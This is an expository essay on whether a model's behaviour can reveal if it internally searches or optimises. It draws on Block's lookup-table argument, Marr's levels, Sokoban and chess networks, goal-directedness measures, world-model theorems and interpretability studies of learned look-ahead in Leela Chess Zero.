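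People can also make the opposite mistake and see a goal where there is none. When b = 3, the route model's ICE curve is 1, 2, 3, 3 with either Program 1 or Program 2. It's natural to describe this curve as taking route a while it is cheaper and then switching to route b, but that fairly describes only how Program 1 works.

Like the bottle cap, a plant is a product of optimisation but does not optimise. Hubinger and colleagues say that plants just follow heuristics that evolution has selected. If we plotted a seedling's direction of growth against the direction of the light, the curve would probably look sensible. Similarly, training selects models whose outputs score well, so sensible curves are evidence that training worked, but a well-trained model will tend to have them whether or not it represents an objective.

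An odd curve doesn't rule out search either. Suppose we change Program 1 so that it keeps the route whose cost is closest to 3, choosing route a in a tie. Its PD curve for a is now 2.5, 2.25, 3, 3.75. The dip at a = 2 would look like a fault to someone who expected the lower cost, but the program still lists the options, scores them and keeps the best one.

### Block's conversation machine

The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument that identical behaviour can come from very different processes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). The paper is about intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all rather than being cleverer than someone else. In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block improved on the idea behind the test before attacking it. In his version, a system is intelligent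 if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, so the result doesn't depend on a judge who might be easily fooled.

He then described a machine that meets this condition.

1. There is a finite number of conversations that people could type in an hour. A very large team of programmers lists all those in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
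2. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
4. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies came from the programmers. He concludes that a capacity for sensible replies isn't enough for intelligence, because whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. Although he describes his machine as searching its list, it only matches text and never compares possible replies to find the best one, so it isn't an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

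Block's psychologism allows that something can be intelligent even if it works differently from us. He imagines Martians who behave just like us but whose minds process information differently, much as two engineers might solve the same problem in different ways. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent. His argument excludes only certain kinds of processing, such as looking up every reply in a list.

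Block uses a chess example to answer the objection that he is simply giving "intelligent" a new meaning. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and seems brilliant, but he is copying each grandmaster's moves and playing them against the other. When we discover this, we stop treating his play as evidence of his intelligence. Block takes this to show that we already accept that behaviour can mislead us about intelligence.

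The most obvious objection is that the list would be impossibly long. Block replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so his machine only has to be logically possible. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, traces the idea of such a machine to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who in 1956 described one with a "dictionary" of replies to every possible input. Shieber accepts Block's logical point but proposes adding a condition that a system's storage must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, which rules out memorising a reply to every input.

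Block had considered a similar condition and said that anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism, because it concerns what happens inside the system. Shieber agrees that the condition is internal but argues that behaviour can reveal whether a system meets it, given a weak assumption about how much information the universe can hold. Their disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a behavioural test. Block's point stands if storage is unlimited, but if it is limited, long enough conversations can rule out some programs.

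*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) challenges the verdict that the machine is unintelligent. McDermott supposes that an ordinary program might one day model a human mind. If that program runs for only an hour, it can pass through only a finite number of states, so an automatic procedure could in principle convert it into a table, just as a programmer might speed up a program by working out its answers in advance. McDermott argues that we should credit the table with whatever mental states we credited to the original program. He thinks people dismiss the table because they look only at the simple program that reads it.

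McDermott may be right that we can't dismiss the table's intelligence without argument, but his case is less persuasive for optimisation. Even if someone filled in Program 2's table by running Program 1, Program 2 would not be an optimiser on Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But if Program 1 had made harmful choices, the table would reproduce them for those 16 inputs.

The proof about explanations requires only that different processes can give the same replies, which Block, Shieber and McDermott all accept, at least in principle. The proof holds whether or not Block's machine is intelligent.

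### Marr's levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for understanding a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to turn inputs into outputs. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

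The three route programs all compute min(a, b), so they are the same at the computational level, but they differ at the algorithmic level. Working through one of them with pencil and paper instead of running it on a laptop would change only the implementation. PD, ICE, ALE and LIME describe what a model computes, and usually only part of it, but whether the model searches depends on its algorithm.

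Block's Martians and his conversation machine both use different algorithms from ours, but he thinks only the machine's algorithm rules out intelligence. Knowing that two systems use different algorithms is therefore not enough to tell whether the difference matters.

Marr's computational level also includes the reason for a computation, which makes it easy to see a goal in a curve. A cash register adds up prices so that customers pay the right amount. This explains why it should add, but the register needn't represent that purpose anywhere. Likewise, "It finds the cheaper route" can be a correct account of what Program 2 is for without describing anything that happens inside it.

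### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the investigator observes only the outputs. If she can also measure how long each answer takes or how much memory the program uses, P and Q may look different even when all their answers match.

It also assumes that the programs agree on every input the method uses, since a single disagreement would tell them apart. Real programs that seem equivalent may disagree somewhere. If we ran Program 3 in standard 64-bit arithmetic with costs of 1 and 10,000,000,000,000,000, rounding would make it return 0, whereas Program 1 would correctly return 1. An investigator who tried that pair would learn something about the algorithm. The original grid, with costs from 1 to 4, contains no such input.

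Finally, the proof doesn't make a table likely. Suppose an investigator is comparing a search program with a table that computes the same function. Her odds after seeing an explanation are

odds after = odds before × P(explanation, if search) / P(explanation, if table)

The two probabilities are equal, so her odds don't change. If she began by thinking search and a table were equally likely, she should still think so. If she had good reason to think a table was a thousand times less likely, perhaps because it would need far more memory than the model has, the explanation gives her no reason to change her mind.

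## What behaviour can show about a model's workings

A table can easily imitate Program 1 because the route model has only 16 inputs. With k routes, each costing from 1 to 4, a table needs 4ᵏ entries, one for each combination of costs, while Program 1 scores only k routes.

| Routes | Entries in the table | Routes that Program 1 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 10 |
| 30 | about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 30 |

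Each entry is one of four numbers and takes two bits, so the table for 30 routes would fill about 288 petabytes. A neural network with 270 million 32-bit weights holds about 8.6 billion bits, just enough for a table covering 16 routes. Each additional route makes the table four times as large.

If a network of this size answers correctly for 30 routes, it can't be storing all the answers. The proof that programs with identical outputs get identical explanations still holds, but one of those programs, the full table, wouldn't fit in the network. Shieber's reply to Block relied on a similar limit on storage. To use this argument, an investigator has to know roughly how large the model is, which is a coarse fact about its internals that she may be able to learn from the size of a file.

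She also has to choose her test inputs with care. If she draws 30 costs at random, there is a 99.98% chance that at least one is 1. A program that always returned 1 would then have about an 84% chance of passing all 1,000 tests if she ran that many. It would be better to pick the lowest cost first and then draw the others from that number upwards, so that all four answers come up often.

Even a well-chosen test leaves programs that neither store every answer nor search. For any number of routes, the lowest cost is

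1 + [no route costs 1] + [no route costs less than 3] + [every route costs 4]

where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. This formula makes three checks and never scores one route against another. A small table can also come back in another form. The order of the costs doesn't affect the answer, so a program could count how many routes have each cost and look up the result. For 30 routes there are only 5,456 possible sets of counts.

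The size argument therefore rules out a table that stores every raw input. It provides little evidence about whether the remaining program searches, because compact rules can exploit regularities in the task, as both of these rules do.

### Whether training favours search

One could try to close this gap by asking which compact programs training is likely to produce. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* that training tends to favour simple models, and that a search procedure can be a very compressed way to store a complicated policy. For example, a general method for solving mazes may be shorter than a list of directions through one long maze. Training that strongly favoured short programs might therefore produce a maze solver even if the training data contained only one maze.

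They add an argument about variety. Suppose that an environment has N kinds of situation and each needs a completely different policy. Measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Let P be the total amount available to training, x the amount the trained model applies by its own search in each situation, and f(x) what training must spend to produce a model capable of that search. Training spreads the rest over all N situations, so each situation receives

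(P − f(x))/N + x

For example, suppose P is 1,000 bits and f(x) is x/20. With 10 situations, a model without search gets 100 bits in each, while putting all 1,000 bits into search gives only 50. With 100 situations, a model without search gets 10 bits in each, while search still gives 50. More variety therefore favours search under these assumptions.

The assumptions are strong, and Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Real situations often have a lot in common, so a single heuristic can serve many of them. A commenter on the post objected that the difficulty of producing a useful search procedure depends heavily on the environment, because practical search needs knowledge of the domain. The authors replied that the difficulty only had to be relatively independent of the environment.

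Other pressures favour heuristics over search. Tic-tac-toe has simple rules for perfect play, so a model can learn to play it perfectly without searching. If training penalises the time a model takes to answer, the optimisation may happen during training instead, leaving the model with precomputed rules. Hubinger and colleagues also expected many models of the time to be networks of finely tuned heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train them than to run them.

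In the comments, one participant argued that, with enough capacity and training, heuristics alone could reach any level of performance. Another tested this claim with a hypothetical game in which a player repeatedly adds "A" or "B" to a string and replaces the result with its SHA256 hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. After ten turns, the first bit of the final code determines who wins. The first participant agreed that heuristics would fail at this game and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, a term nobody had defined.

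The starting position matters a lot in this game. If every game starts from an empty string, a player has to move in only 1,023 positions, and a small table can store the best move for each. In the one-player version that starts from a random string, a table would be useless, and no known shortcut predicts the code without computing it. About half of the possible sequences win, so a model that won nearly every time would almost certainly be working out where some sequences lead and choosing one that wins.

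Behaviour can thus provide strong evidence of look-ahead if the task leaves no other practical way to succeed. This evidence depends on assumptions about which shortcuts exist. Cryptographers have good reasons for their assumptions about hash functions, but we know much less about what a large collection of heuristics can do in driving, conversation or chess.

### New puzzles and extra time

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, tested for planning entirely through an agent's behaviour. They asked whether the agent copes with new situations, learns from little data and makes good use of extra time to think. They chose this approach because they doubted that a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly.

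The main test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead often helps. The network learned by trial and error, and its designers gave it no model of the game or search procedure. It had three recurrent modules, which keep information from earlier steps, and ran through them three times before each move.

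After a billion steps of training, the main network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set, and a large network without recurrence solved 96%. When Guez and colleagues limited training to 10,000 levels, the main network did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, and a smaller version did 33.5 points worse. When the number of boxes rose from the four used in training to seven, the main network's performance fell by 3.5% and the smaller network's by 18.5%.

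These results make memorisation very unlikely, but how well a system generalises is a poor guide to whether it searches. An earlier system called I2A, which is designed to simulate future steps explicitly, solved only 84% of the ordinary test levels, and its performance dropped by 34% on levels with seven boxes. It therefore generalised worse than a network that might not look ahead at all.

In a more specific test, Guez and colleagues gave the trained network extra time to compute by forcing it to stay still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while it continued to process the same picture. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network didn't improve, so extra time doesn't help every recurrent network.

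Later studies of the same kind of network found similar effects. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps and a slight decline beyond 16. The extra steps helped most on levels with long solutions. In one example, the network pushed its first box about four steps too early, and waiting six steps prevented the mistake. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed the benefit on medium and hard levels when the network waited up to five steps.

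Extra time would not improve the choices of a table that matches pictures to moves, since it would return the same entry each time. These networks keep computing something useful during the extra time, but it need not be a search. Newton's method for finding the square root of 2 also gives better answers with more steps (1, 1.5, 1.417, 1.4142), without comparing a set of options. In the Sokoban network, information may need several steps to travel from one part of the grid to another. Guez and colleagues added connections to speed this up, but the delay could still be why extra time helps.

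The 2024 study also found that the benefit of thinking time didn't correlate with how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. If the network searches, it probably doesn't search the way A* does, though it may use another kind of search.

Strictly speaking, the proof also applies to the thinking-time test. The network's output depends on everything it has received since the level began, so waiting five steps gives it a different sequence of inputs. A table of whole sequences could contain better moves for the longer ones. Nobody would expect a real network to contain such a table, but that expectation comes from the size argument.

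People's habits can create the same ambiguity. Suppose a commuter usually takes a bridge but switches to a tunnel on the day the toll rises. She may have compared the two costs, or she may habitually take the tunnel whenever a warning light is on at the bridge. If an experimenter raised the toll, told her about it and left the light off, and she still switched, that would rule out a habit based on the light. But she might also have a habit of switching when she hears an announcement. Each new situation rules out the habits that would fail in it, but a habit with a more complex cue can remain a possible explanation.

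### Strong chess without explicit search

High skill at a task that seems to require planning may not be evidence of search. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, which explores the moves that might follow each move. One commenter expected that a very large bundle of heuristics could play well instead.

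In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained such a network. They took 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through possible continuations, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This gave 15.3 billion training examples. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict Stockfish's estimates from the position and the proposed move.

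To choose a move, the system runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It doesn't explicitly look at any later position. Its rating in fast games against people on Lichess was 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was 2299.

Memorisation can't explain this. About 15% of the test positions, mostly from the opening moves, also appeared in training, but only 1.33% of the starting positions in a set of 10,000 puzzles did. The network solved 95.4% of these puzzles, where a solution had to include the whole correct sequence of moves. AlphaZero, which combines a network with explicit tree search, solved 95.6%. From these two scores alone, one could hardly guess that only one of the systems had a tree search written into it.

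The phrase "without explicit search" leaves open whether the complete system is an optimiser and how the network computes its scores. The system lists the legal moves, scores each and keeps the best, just as Program 1 does with routes. There is a good case for calling it an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, although its programmers wrote the step that makes it one. The question about the network is harder. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a transformer, the type of network they used, might learn to carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers.

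In a smaller network whose number of parameters was held fixed, puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with 16, and fell slightly with 32. Depth clearly helps, which would make sense if the layers were looking ahead, but also if they were building up more complicated patterns from simpler ones.

The network's mistakes are also hard to interpret. In winning positions it sometimes switched between plans and failed to finish the game. A lack of foresight could explain this, but so could the training data, which gave every forced win the same score of 100%, whether it took three moves or five. Even a network that looked far ahead could have learned from those scores to treat quick and slow wins alike. For play on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them were almost certainly winning, so the playing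 system had a little help from search.

### Definitions of agency based on behaviour

Some researchers avoid the question of mechanism by defining an agent through its behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways to describe a system. A device description gives a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent description gives a goal, from which one works out what the system should do. They start with even odds, so

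P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed outputs averaged over the possible agents, and M_d is the same average over the possible devices.

The route model gives a small example if it outputs the cheaper route instead of that route's cost. We leave out the four ties and test each of the other 12 pairs once. The model outputs the cheaper route every time.

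1. Describe the agent as something that wants low cost but errs at an unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Averaged over these rates, the probability of 12 correct choices is 1/13.
2. Describe the device as a separate, unknown response to each pair. The probability of any particular set of 12 responses is then 1/2¹², or 1/4,096.
3. The probability that the system is an agent is (1/13) / (1/13 + 1/4,096), which is 99.7%.

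A table that stored the 12 answers would also score 99.7%, even though it is the sort of thing step 2 describes. The formula favours the agent description because a single goal predicts all 12 answers, while a table could have contained any answers.

The result also depends on which devices one considers. Suppose a device can respond to which of the two costs is lower, and needs only one response for each case. Its probability of producing the 12 answers rises to 1/49, and the probability that the system is an agent falls to 79%, even though the system has not changed.

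Orseau and colleagues wouldn't regard this as a defect, since they set out to measure a subjective probability that depends on what the observer knows. They say that people can be strongly inclined to describe even an entirely reactive system as an agent. Their example is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without tree search, which is much easier to describe as wanting to win than by listing its weights.

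They planned their own experiments in a grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. The devices respond to the previous move and the kind of cell ahead, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules. For the general case, they propose giving shorter programs more weight. But if running time is ignored, a device's program can include a short program that works out what an agent would do, so any agent can also be described as a device by a fairly short program. They therefore also consider a version that penalises slow programs.

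Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might count as an agent that wants less water to flow. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The rock doesn't fit this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

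In one example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. A mouse that wants cheese should switch to choosing left if it learns that the experimenter has made the cheese more likely to be there. It should also switch if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice usually sends it the opposite way to the one it chooses.

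This test requires more than a single run of good behaviour, and it can expose accidental success. But it doesn't distinguish between the three route programs. If the numbers became payments to the traveller instead of costs, all three would still return the lower number, so none would adapt. If we instead count a change in the costs as a change in the world, all three respond correctly, including the table.

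Kenton and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about trained models. A policy with fixed weights generally won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects, so it usually isn't an agent by itself under their definition. The policy and its training process together do count as an agent, because training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy. This sensibly explains where the goal-directedness came from, but someone looking for a mesa-optimiser wants to know what the trained model does after training has stopped.

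*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that is easier to calculate. It defines a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting that policy by choosing a random reward and finding a nearly optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. Xu and Rivera estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If both kinds are equally common and the classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of coming from a reward, the policy's score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

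Xu and Rivera tested this on randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions. Policies with higher scores tended to stay in one state less often and to reach more of the other states. In such an environment, a policy can be a list of ten actions, one for each state. A search may have produced a high-scoring list, as with Program 2's table, but the list doesn't perform a search itself. In a further experiment on a language model, they gave their classifier the model's activations, so it wasn't a purely behavioural test.

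Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They focus on MacDermott and colleagues' definition, under which a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its decisions well by assuming it is pursuing a goal. They consider a mouse in a maze with no cheese, where every path is equally good for finding cheese, so seeking it looks the same as wandering at random. They acknowledge that MacDermott and colleagues give this mouse a score of zero, but it would score zero however much it wanted cheese. Another method, by Everitt and colleagues, first measures a system's abilities and then checks how fully it uses them.

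Their deeper objection is that behaviour rarely determines a single goal. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food. In the route model, "take the cheaper route" and "take the route whose cost is closest to 1" fit all 16 pairs equally well, and could lead to different choices only if a cost fell below 1. It also quickly becomes impractical to calculate what each agent would do to achieve its goal when several agents respond to one another.

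The shift from 99.7% to 79% in the route example supports Rajcic and Søgaard on one point, that a score depends on which descriptions are compared. Some descriptions are still better than others, because they predict behaviour in new cases more accurately. Someone who expects the route model to choose low costs will predict its choices well with 30 routes, while someone who memorised its first 12 answers won't. None of these measures is designed to show whether the model lists and scores the routes.

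### Recovering a model of the world through queries

Behaviour can sometimes reveal a specific part of what a system has learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent can recover a model of its environment. This world model estimates the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

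The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can reach each state from any other, and that the transition probabilities don't change. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state, has at least two actions and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. The agent must accept goals as inputs, including sequences of up to n sub-goals and choices between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

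If P is the true probability of a transition, one can then calculate an estimate from the agent's choices whose error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an agent that never fails and a transition with probability 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle 51 sub-goals, and at most 0.05 if it can handle 201. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one must handle 101 sub-goals to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. So an agent that often fails can still reveal an accurate world model if it can pursue long enough goals.

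The proof shows how to extract the estimates. Suppose a bridge is open with probability 0.7 each time a traveller tries it, independently of the other times.

1. Give the agent a choice between two goals. Moving left first commits it to trying the bridge ten times and finding it open at most k times. Moving right first commits it to finding the bridge open more than k times.
2. Record its first move. A good agent chooses the side that is more likely to succeed.
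3. Repeat this with other values of k and find where the agent's choice changes.

The bridge has a 35% chance of being open at most six times out of ten and a 62% chance of being open at most seven times. A perfect agent therefore moves right when k is 6 and left when k is 7. From these choices, the investigator can estimate that the bridge is open with a probability of about 0.7, without looking inside the model or trying the bridge herself.

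Richens and colleagues also show that the agent must be able to pursue longer goals. Even if an agent is optimal for goals that concern only its next step, its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they trained agents on random experience and recovered world models from the agents' choices. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models' average error was low and fell as the agents became able to achieve longer goals.

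*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or choose partly at random. For agents that choose partly at random, the result requires a failure rate below one half and gives a less accurate estimate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed. The new proof uses a set of goals that grows exponentially with goal length, while the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially.

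These theorems are probably the best argument that behaviour can reveal something about what is inside a model, because they show that certain abilities require certain information. But Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses that world model to plan.

An enormous table of a planner's choices would give the same probabilities as the planner. The table encodes the planner's world model the way a list of quickest journeys encodes some facts about a railway.

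With so many possible goals, such a table soon becomes too large for any real agent. A compact agent that handles them all has to combine its information about the world with the goal it receives, which makes planning a more plausible explanation, though still not the only one. An agent could answer every question about the bridge by storing the number 7 and moving left if k is at least 7 and right otherwise. The investigator would correctly recover the probability of 0.7, even though the agent only compared k with 7 and never predicted what would happen at the bridge.

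## What researchers have found by looking inside networks

An investigator who can open a model can change part of its program and see which answers change. If she changes "keep the cheapest" to "keep the most expensive" in Program 1 of the route model, the program returns the higher cost. Its answer changes for the 12 pairs in which the costs differ and stays the same for the four ties. In Program 2, changing one cell of the table changes only one answer, so she would have to rewrite 12 cells to make the table return the higher cost.

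If one small edit redirects most of the answers, the program probably isn't a table. It may not be a search either, because Program 3 responds to an edit in the same way. If she changes the minus sign in front of |a − b| to a plus, the formula becomes (a + b + |a − b|)/2, which gives the higher cost, and the same 12 answers change. To show that a program searches, she has to find the options inside it and the values used to choose between them.

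In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) expect a general-purpose search procedure to be retargetable, meaning that it takes its goal as a separate input and can look for something else when the goal changes. They also warn that a learned search may not contain a list of complete solutions. For example, a chess player might search through the threats she has to answer instead of whole sequences of moves, and a researcher who looked only for candidate moves would miss that search.

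Studies of real networks differ in how much of a search process they have found. A commuter who pictures tomorrow's traffic on the bridge is representing a future. If she also pictures the tunnel, and the comparison affects her choice, she is evaluating options. To show that she is doing a full search with an objective, we would also need to find what she ranks the options by, such as time or cost, and show that it determines which one she takes.

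### Probes, patching and ablation

Researchers rarely know in advance which of a network's numbers to change. They use three main techniques to find out.

A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that quantity, but the network may not use it. For example, Program 3 computes the sum of the two routes' costs and the gap between them, which are 6 and 2 for the pair (2, 4). A probe could add these and halve the result to get 4, the higher cost, and the same rule would work for all 16 pairs. Yet Program 3 never computes the higher cost. NicholasKees and janus similarly worry that probes that seem to find the concept of king safety in the chess program AlphaZero might be detecting something that usually goes with it, such as the number of pieces on the board.

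Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the output. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and sees how the output changes. If we run Program 1 on (2, 4) and copy in route b's score from a run on (2, 1), the program compares 2 with 1 and returns 1, as if route b cost 1. Program 3 has no score for route b to copy. If we copy the gap instead, which is 1 for (2, 1), Program 3 returns (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5, which isn't the cost of any route in either run. Patching can therefore distinguish two programs that respond identically to the "dearest" edit.

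Ablation removes part of a network's computation, usually by setting some values to zero. If the output hardly changes, that part probably wasn't important for this input. A large change is harder to interpret, because zero can be a meaningful value. If we set route b's score to zero in Program 1, the program will treat route b as the best route and return 0. So researchers compare the effect with that of ablating other parts of the same network.

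### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only Leela's policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. This network has 109 million parameters and reaches a Lichess rating of over 2600 without external search. It is a transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores at a particular square.

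Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which look-ahead would be useful. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a best continuation of at least three moves (counting each player's turn as one move). They removed the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, and then those that Leela itself failed to solve. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

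In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice. To test this across all the puzzles, Jenner and colleagues made an altered version of each position, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose alterations that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network's output, since a change that matters only to the stronger network is more likely to involve look-ahead. They then patched activations from the altered position into the run on the original one, one square and layer at a time.

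They measured the effect as the fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, they excluded the altered square and the square where the first move lands, which both matter for obvious reasons, and took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. This averaged only 0.55, which would take 50% down to about 37%.

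A transformer moves information between positions with components called attention heads. Jenner and colleagues found one head in layer 12 that often carries information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. When they set this connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million in the network, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections all at once had much less effect.

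A further experiment makes it less likely that the network has simply learned to recognise important squares. Some of Leela's heads connect squares that a particular piece can move between, including 29 heads for rooks and 22 for knights. The researchers took puzzles that continue beyond the third move and stopped the heads for the piece making that move from carrying information out of its new square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while doing the same to the heads for other pieces had little effect. The piece's possible next moves from its new square seem to matter, as well as the square itself.

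Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the first move's. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. Such high accuracy was possible because they chose puzzles that Leela solves and that have only one best line.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. They don't show that it evaluates options, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line and didn't test whether the network compares it with others. They also don't measure how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions, most of which are simpler than these puzzles. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's estimates has a similar design and strength, so it may look ahead internally too.

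Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer lines. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected Leela's choice of first move in most types of five-move puzzle. Probes could also predict the landing square of the seventh move, with accuracy that was low but higher than that of probes on a random network.

Cruz then looked for signs that the network evaluates more than one line, using 609 puzzles in which Leela gave roughly equal probability to two good first moves. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. We would expect this if the network's preference for a first move depended on what could follow it. This is some evidence that the network evaluates options, though it doesn't show what the network scores them by.

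The mechanism also varied with the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent's reply was a capture on the square where the first move had landed. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head mattered much. The layer 12 head was more important in lines that ended in checkmate, and another head was more active in lines that didn't. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't show whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

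A general search procedure should perhaps work the same way for every type of position, so a mechanism that varies by type would be evidence for pattern matching. But NicholasKees and janus point out that a transformer doesn't reuse a layer's weights during a single pass. If a search needs to evaluate positions several times, the network has to learn the evaluation separately in each place. Even a real search might therefore look like a patchwork of separate mechanisms.

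### Solutions that later layers override

A network can find the right move by looking ahead and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested what the same Leela network would play after each layer by switching off the computations in all later layers and reading the resulting move probabilities. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the complete network did not.

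They selected 8,648 such puzzles with the criteria that Jenner and colleagues had used, except that the full network had to fail. The same criteria gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They also required the network to give a probability of over 50% to each of the player's later moves once the correct earlier moves had been played. This excluded puzzles in which an early layer had found the right first move by chance and the network couldn't have continued.

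Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on these failures and got much the same results. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. Cutting the single connection in layer 12 reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

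In these puzzles, the network computes the right move in its intermediate layers but then plays a different one, usually a quiet move that neither captures nor gives check. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, for which a single step of reliable look-ahead should be enough. Someone who saw only the outputs would therefore probably conclude that no look-ahead had taken place.

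An investigator who ran more queries would get a hint that something was wrong. The network has a second output, which predicts the result of the game from the current position. She could play the correct move and the network's own choice on separate boards and compare the predictions. In 97% of the puzzles, the network predicts a better chance of winning after the correct move. This shows only that the network can recognise the better position once someone has set it up, not that it had considered that position when it chose its move.

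Sandmann and colleagues think that a learned preference for safety overrides the solutions. About 87% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice, and the later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. To test this, they added a fixed direction to the network's activations at layer 13, chosen to make it put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

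On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of steering raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. Some of the gain came from puzzles that no layer had previously solved, so steering must do more than recover solutions the network had already found. It may simply push the network towards aggressive moves, which are right unusually often in puzzles. The experiment supports the view that caution causes many of the failures, but it doesn't show how the last layers produce that caution.

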